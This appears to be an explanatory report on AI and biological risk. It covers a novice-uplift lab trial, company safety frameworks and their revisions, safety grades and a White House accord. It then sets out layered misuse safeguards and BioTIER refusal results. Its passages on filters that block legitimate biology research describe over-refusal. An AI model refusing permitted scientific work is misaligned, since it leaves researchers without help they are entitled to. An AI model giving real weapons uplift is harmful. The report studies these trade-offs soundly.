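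If knowing what to ask is the obstacle, trained people should gain more than novices. Anthropic has tested biologists with PhDs, but only on written plans. In one trial it reported, those using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable. METR expects laboratory trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

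### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Some people took the Active Site results as confirmation that biology depends on skills that no text can teach. Romero-Severson and colleagues had already argued that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, often stops an untrained person. The popularity of YouTube in the trial fits this view, since handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

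Others blamed the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a joint SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. It focused on assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse. The first step in that task, choosing the right pieces from a supplied set, needs no manual skill.

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 29 had a plan that could have worked. The notebooks showed that 27 of the others used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four combined the right pieces with the wrong method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% (12 of 29). The original analysis implied a rate of 21% (12 of 56), which made it look as though most people had failed at the bench, because it counted everyone who had requested the right pieces, including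 many who had also requested wrong ones.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one. The models had often given incorrect advice on these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because the 31 might have failed in the lab even with a workable plan. The people who chose correctly may also have been more able already. On these figures, a lack of hands-on skill is still a real obstacle, but it explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

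The same analysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Better advice should raise the success rate, though only a new trial can measure by how much.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak dispute the idea of a skill barrier more directly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026). They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Handling a pipette takes days with supervision and weeks without it, running a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

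The trial supports part of this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it alone. But students earn those degrees with teachers, and only about 6% of the unsupervised novices finished all three core tasks in eight weeks. A determined person could keep going for longer.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They rely on examples of what models will explain, not on a comparison of people with and without AI, so their evidence doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the advice.

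The trial's conditions could make it overestimate or underestimate what novices can do with AI. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so a novice working outside the trial would find the work harder. But METR points out that such a trial measures the model together with the user's skill at using it, and users improve with practice. People may also build tools on top of a model in the months after its release, and a trial that starts right after release won't include them.

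### How old the evidence is

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session on 22 August 2025. The gap between the models participants used and the newest ones was mostly longer. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May. By publication, the companies were offering GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in early February 2026, almost ten months after o3 and about eight and a half months after Claude Opus 4. Participants also had GPT-5, released six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, but only for about the last two weeks.

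By December 2026, Opus 4 and o3 are more than 18 months old, which is longer than the period in NTI's statement. Frontier models have improved greatly on written virology tests in that time. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how much current models can help novices. It is still useful as a baseline because it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

Industry money paid for part of the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues list Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum as funders. The forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, said in an undated announcement, *Latest from the FMF*, that the two organisations were funding a large wet-lab study of novices with and without AI. The funders are the same and the description closely matches, so that study is almost certainly this trial, now finished and published. Each funder had a representative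 on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design. Pre-registration and public analysis code also make it harder for a funder to shape the result.

MATS's *Active Site*, a notice from a research training programme seeking fellows to work with the non-profit Active Site, describes a newer novice uplift study by the non-profit, from 2026. The study's data should include chat logs, notebooks and task results, but Active Site has not yet reported its findings.

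METR wants such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies run on each model. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost was below METR's figure of $2.9 million for one widely used biology benchmark. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a trial's results are worrying, which isn't possible for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

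The Active Site trial took 237 days from its first session to publication. On the same schedule, the results of a trial that began in early December 2026 would be published at the end of July 2027, about a month before NTI's period ends.

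## What have AI companies promised about biological risk, and have they kept to it?

AI companies have mostly kept their promises to add biological safeguards, but have weakened the promises that might have required them to pause. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stronger protections before anyone had shown that their models needed them. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

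### From pledges to safety frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers including helping people make biological weapons. They did not say what test result would be bad enough to hold a model back.

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release any model whose risk they could not keep below that point.

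Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these documents.

Some companies that signed the Seoul commitments haven't fully kept them. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed as Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute urged the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. The commitments include no penalties, so neither company faced one.

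### Where the companies draw the line

The table compares the biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
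| What the company must then do | Keep its protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025 | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Tighten security, and approve a written safety case before general release |
| Upper threshold | The model can stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the laboratory cycle without human intervention | No separate level |
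| What the company must then do | Extend its protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Have safeguards during development as well as before release | Not applicable |

The lower thresholds are similar. A model crosses each one if it gives real help to someone who isn't an expert, but none includes a test score that would determine this. A company's own staff decide whether the evidence shows "significant" or "meaningful" help.

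Both Anthropic and OpenAI measure that help against a fixed point in the past. For its upper threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing a team that has the new model with one that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's lower threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline is a sensible precaution because if companies compared each model with whatever was already on sale, every release would seem to add only a little, and many small additions could add up to a dangerous amount of help without any company crossing its own threshold.

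Anthropic's upper threshold concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but lacks certain specialists, who number in the hundreds worldwide. A model would reach the threshold if it could replace those specialists at every stage, from design to use, of a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Crossing that line commits Anthropic to less than the definition might suggest. It promises to extend its existing kind of protection to more uses and to share what it learns with policymakers. It also recommends that any developer in this position should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get round the model's safeguards or do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. But this recommendation is for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. It thinks following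 it would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as enough to stop state-level hackers from stealing a model.

### Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

The thresholds first had practical consequences in the spring and summer of 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had reserved for models that might help people with basic training make biological or similar weapons. The protections include filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on trusted users and stronger security against theft. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, although it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

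OpenAI took the same approach eight weeks later. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, the company rated its new agent "High" for biological and chemical capability and activated the safeguards that go with that rating. OpenAI defines "High" as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and called the decision precautionary.

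These decisions are the strongest evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. The frameworks did well on timing, because the companies acted without waiting for proof. Results from the Active Site trial came out nine months after Anthropic acted, and even then they left it unclear whether models of that generation gave novices meaningful help.

The thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason to prepare. In October 2024, when it had no model that needed ASL-3 protections, Anthropic published a description of the filters, monitoring and access checks it planned to build. These safeguards were ready seven months later. Without a threshold to prepare for, a company might have started that work only after an alarming test result.

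One reason not to read too much into the episode is that Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet eight days before it launched Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The May 2025 revision also excluded other sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic explained that the threat it had in mind was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a general way around the filters than from theft. That is a reasonable argument about biological misuse, but it would have been more reassuring if Anthropic had made it some months earlier.

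The other reason is that keeping the promise required little sacrifice. Both companies released their models on the day they announced the stronger protections, and neither had to give up a product. A harder test would have been a model that crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had committed in its framework to pause in that situation, but it removed the commitment before having to act on it.

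### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop work if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did.

Williams and Freund trace how an escape clause in Anthropic's pledge broadened over time. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its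 pledge was unconditional.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

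Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would mean an expensive upgrade or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that meeting the ASL-3 standard had taken a lot of effort and that nobody could currently achieve RAND's highest level of security.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word and that some now consider company safety commitments worthless. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that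 Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic offered more openness in exchange. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explaining why it decided to go ahead. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. In March, Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic was still evaluating itself. A revision in April partly addressed this objection by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

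When the danger is biological, the argument about competitors is strongest if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, because a pause then achieves little. A pause achieves most when the company is ahead, because for a while the help isn't available anywhere else. Anthropic accepts this logic and still promises to delay development when it has a clear lead. However, the promise covers only "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to the automation of research, and for now it considers only research on AI itself. A model could therefore cross the upper biological threshold while Anthropic was well ahead of every rival, without creating any specific obligation to wait. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, which leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

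The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made in Seoul not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. That promise contained no exception for competition.

### Revising the rules

Anthropic changed its framework several times before 2026, usually to give itself more flexibility. In its first year under the policy, it finished a round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and, in one area, did not design its tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before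 building models at the level below.

Each of these changes has a decent explanation, but the May 2026 revision is more troubling because of its timing. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the upper biological threshold had referred to a model that assisted expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The change took effect on 26 May, and in June the company released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as near but below the upper threshold.

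The new wording may well describe the danger better, since giving a team some assistance is a vague standard that almost any good model might meet. But replacing a specialist is harder than helping one, and Anthropic adopted this higher threshold shortly before measuring a model against it. Mythos 5 fell short because of weaknesses in originality and strategic judgement, which are exactly the qualities that separate a specialist from a useful assistant. Nobody outside the company can easily tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the April threshold.

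Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The board approves each change after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, and much of this criticism would be impossible without it. Companies that publish less may have done the same or worse.

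OpenAI made a similar exception in the April 2025 edition of its framework, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies facing the same competition seem to have arrived at the same exception, and the timing means the industry's retreat can't be explained only by others copying Anthropic.

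### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on safety four times. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators. The final scores are averages on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

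| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The grades cover every kind of AI risk, so they are only a rough guide to how companies handle biological risk. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on AI, and two of the indicators reflect that by giving companies credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Both indicators are in the information sharing area and do not affect the last column of the table, which is based on how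 a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.

The written comments are more useful than the letters. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. xAI has published thresholds but has no procedure that links crossing one to a decision about release. Thresholds depend on whoever has the authority to enforce them, and at each of these companies that person is either the chief executive or hard to identify.

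DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework. The institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own actions. Mistral came last, despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

These gaps matter more than one would expect from the companies' market share, because all four release open-weight models. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a capability that Anthropic or OpenAI considers worth guarding may soon be available from a developer that has made no promises. The estimate also makes the leading companies' complaint about careless rivals more credible.

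### The White House Accord

Three years after the first White House commitments, the US government asked for a new set. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

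The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems it finds
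- an independent outside auditor that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The first layer lists biosecurity among the risks to monitor, alongside cybersecurity and chemical threats. The signatories were more specific about hacking and agreed that their models should not get into computer systems in unintended ways, probably because several of them had recently disclosed such incidents.

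The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
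| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

Much of this is familiar to Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety teams and outside testers. xAI, which the Future of Life Institute criticised in July for lacking a serious safety team, has more to do. The dates are also an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

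It will be harder to check whether the auditor makes a difference. Each company hires its own auditor and writes the standards its controls have to meet, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work as intended. The companies have set no date by which an audit must finish, and they have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. According to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the plans due in December will cover biosecurity. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the controls in terms of models reaching computer systems unexpectedly. A company could probably meet every deadline with a plan that says little about biology.

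The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text does leave open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

### Speed, expertise and competition

The argument for leaving this to companies is that they can act faster than legislatures and know more about their models. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 based on their own tests, when a legislature would have had almost no evidence to act on. Only the developer can examine a model while it is still in training. The details of testing also change quickly. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a law that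 specified the tests used in 2024 would now require developers to measure skills that nearly every leading model has.

But a company that can tighten its rules in a few weeks can loosen them just as fast, and in 2026 Anthropic did both.

Most of the evidence that competition weakens safety promises comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for ending its pause pledge, and OpenAI included it in its framework as grounds for an exception. In the first half of 2026, both companies and the head of Google DeepMind said they would support slowing or pausing development, but the Future of Life Institute points out that they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

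So far, competition has weakened companies' promises about future safeguards more than the safeguards already in use. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are still in place, and the company has committed to keeping them whatever its rivals do. These protections may have survived because they are affordable. Most customers never ask about dangerous biology, so blocking such questions loses a company little business, while a biological disaster traced to its model would be ruinous. Security that could withstand a hostile state costs far more, as does holding back a finished model while rivals sell theirs. Anthropic has moved that security standard into its recommendations for the industry and no longer promises such a delay.

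A company would face these costs if its model crossed the upper biological threshold, and Anthropic says its Mythos models are close to it. If a successor crosses it, the decision about what to do next will rest mostly with Anthropic, which stands to lose from caution.

In its policy, Anthropic recommends a different arrangement, in which outside bodies decide which developers must justify the safety of their models and whether the justification is good enough, preferably under rules that are consistent across countries. Karnofsky has said that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign for it harder than Anthropic has.

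## How do companies restrict biological misuse of their most capable models?

Companies that run frontier models on their own computers protect them in four main ways: they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter users' questions and the model's answers, monitor accounts for worrying patterns, and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. The strictest models now refuse nearly all the high-risk biology questions SecureBio asks, but they also refuse legitimate requests from scientists. Rival models still answer many of SecureBio's questions.

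### The four layers

Companies first train their models to refuse dangerous requests. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer trains it on examples of requests and good replies, including refusals to help with weapons. People or other AI models then compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), this changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. Anyone who can retrain the model may be able to undo the change, which is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for those whose weights are kept private.

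Filters are separate programs that check requests, answers or both. The simplest look for particular words. More advanced ones, called classifiers, are smaller AI models that estimate how likely a text is to contain something harmful. A company can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, so this layer is the easiest to update quickly.

A series of questions may look worrying as a whole even if a classifier flags none of them individually. Companies therefore also monitor accounts over time and ban users whose behaviour suggests an attempt at misuse. This requires keeping records of what customers type, which many research organisations dislike. Anthropic keeps these records for 30 days by default for its most capable models, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company is introducing a system that runs the checks on data in the customer's own storage.

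Managed access, the newest layer of protection, restricts use according to who the user is. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum classed identity checks for particular capabilities as experimental or proposed. By then, every member company's safety framework already included refusal training and automated monitoring. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a biology model that only approved organisations could use.

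The forum recommends combining layers that fail for different reasons. If each of three layers missed one dangerous request in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get past all three. The benefit shrinks when failures share a cause, as they can in biology, where a dangerous project can look like vaccine research to the model, the classifier and the person reviewing the account. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reported that outside testers, including the US government, have doubted the robustness of some of these safeguards.

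### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026 with extra safeguards that it says block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology. Only selected users have access to Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards relaxed.

When a classifier detects a biology request that it was trained to block, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. HLTH (2026), a health-industry publisher, reported that the weaker model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. By August it was Claude Opus 5.

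At first, almost every biology request went to the weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers, which was more awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery. Anthropic says it knew the filter would frustrate biologists, but chose a very broad one because building a precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

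Anthropic replaced the filter on 7 August. The filter is a classifier trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to stop. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks.

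Working biologists gained much less, because Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. As a deliberate safety margin, it also sends some requests that are very probably harmless. Later in August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world but limited those in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. R&D World reported in September that Fable 5.1 also sent flagged life-science requests to a weaker model.

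A fallback to a weaker model is less restrictive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, and the weaker model has its own safeguards. This approach also relies on the weaker model being much less capable, which may not last. On a test of designing protein binders, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to a small set of vetted organisations. This is one test, and most uses of binder design are medical. Still, as the Opus models improve, protection will depend less on their limited capabilities and more on their refusals and filters.

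### Wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests

Any filter produces both false positives, which block harmless requests, and false negatives, which let dangerous ones through. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 biology requests, of which 20 come from people seeking dangerous help.

| Filter | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests allowed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
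| Broad filter | 19 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Same filter on a looser setting | 14 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Retrained filter | 19 | 1 | 6,000 |

The broad filter catches 95% of dangerous requests, but because such requests are so rare, only about one in 2,100 of the requests it blocks is dangerous.

Loosening the setting allows 34,000 more harmless requests and five more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if allowing one dangerous request does less harm than blocking 6,800 harmless ones. This may be true of a question about a mild toxin, but it clearly isn't true of serious help with a pandemic agent. Anthropic used this reasoning to justify being strict at launch, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic while false positives were a temporary frustration.

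Retraining is better because it makes the filter more accurate instead of merely more lenient. Anthropic says it retrained its filter, but the two changes can look the same to outsiders because total blocks fall by 85% in both the second and third rows. Telling them apart requires knowing how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. An outside tester could measure how often dangerous requests get through, using a confidential set of questions, and publish only the result.

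### How the companies compare on BioTIER

SecureBio's test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), measured both kinds of mistake in 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which, under the benchmark's rules, a model should refuse to give any ordinary user. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a model should discuss only with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately borderline.

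The testers ran each prompt ten times on each model. Three other AI models then voted on whether each reply substantively answered the prompt. A partial answer with a warning still counted as an answer.

| Model | Developer | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 95–98% |
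| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 73.4% | About 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | OpenAI | 47.1% | About 98–100% |
| Mistral's three models | Mistral | 9–10% | About 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | DeepSeek | 5.6% | About 98–100% |

Models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also refused more of the harmless ones. But the harmless prompts they refused were mostly borderline, and SecureBio concludes that better definitions could fix much of the problem. Claude models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The small Claude Haiku 4.5, however, refused only 41.1% of the high-risk prompts, which fits Anthropic's policy of reserving its strongest safeguards for its most capable models.

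These scores depend on which prompts SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. A company might let any user discuss the 149 dual-use topics. If its model refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered the rest, it would score 62.6%, so a score in the sixties could reflect a different policy instead of a weak safeguard. That policy can't explain a lower score, such as GPT-5.5's 52.3% in July. GPT-5.5 refused about 208 prompts, so it must have answered at least 40 of the most dangerous ones in a typical run.

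That July figure came from a second round of tests, which Marshall and colleagues ran on four leading models weeks after the first. GPT-5.5 had refused 67.2% in May. Grok 4.20's refusal rate fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 28 percentage points to 73.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. An evaluation done at release can therefore be out of date within two months, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

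Encouragingly, Google made Gemini much stricter on dangerous topics between May and July while barely changing its answers to harmless prompts. A filter outside the model produced almost all of Gemini's refusals in July, but none in May.

One company's strictness has a limited effect if its competitors are lenient. Between them, the four models answered around 60% of the high-risk prompts in July. Claude added nothing to that total, but someone willing to use all four could still get those answers. More recent results aren't much better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% for Beam, the second highest among 13 models. At least 11 of the 13 therefore answered more than a third of the high-risk prompts.

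BioTIER uses direct questions, with no follow-ups or attempts to trick the model. It also doesn't measure whether answers are correct or useful, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model gives real uplift. Its results are better evidence of what a company has chosen to block than of how well those blocks would withstand a determined attacker.

### Managed access in practice

A filter that blocks professional virology is acceptable only if virologists have another way to use the model for their work. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI has since created several ways for them to get access.

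OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its family of biology models. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper oversight and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI began with business customers in the United States in April and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

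OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers:

- *Discovery* is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses an older model and has stricter monitoring.
- *Research* includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. Approval for Discovery doesn't count as approval for Research.

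Someone with authority to represent an organisation applies to OpenAI, verifies the organisation and explains its planned research. A member of OpenAI's staff then reviews the application, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. If OpenAI approves it, an administrator accepts the terms and chooses which colleagues can use the model. They may use it only for internal work and can't build it into a product for outside customers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for vetted organisations that want to use the company's general-purpose models for biology.

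University laboratories in the United States can apply for access through their lead scientist under an academic plan. Laboratories elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI, which may be harder to get for a small public institute in a poorer country than for a drug company. Such institutes often work on the infectious diseases for which access would be most valuable.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by late August. R&D World reported that in September it was still open only by invitation to selected American organisations. Life scientists can now apply, and those who pass the checks can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying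 model as the public Fable 5.2.

Managed access can reduce how much legitimate work a strict filter blocks, but only as fast as companies can check people. Biologists waited more than two months after Fable 5's launch before Anthropic enrolled anyone in its programme, and OpenAI took almost five months to extend GPT-Rosalind beyond the United States. Companies also learn little about each person in an organisation by checking the organisation, which is probably why both Anthropic and OpenAI continue to monitor approved customers.

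### Five cases from Anthropic's misuse report

Some evidence from account monitoring became public in September 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* summarises the report's five biological cases, in which researchers used Claude for advanced work on viruses or toxins.

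Anthropic judged that these researchers' work could support weapons development, but acknowledged that the same knowledge could lead to a vaccine or a cure. It did not allege that any of the researchers meant to cause harm. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies.

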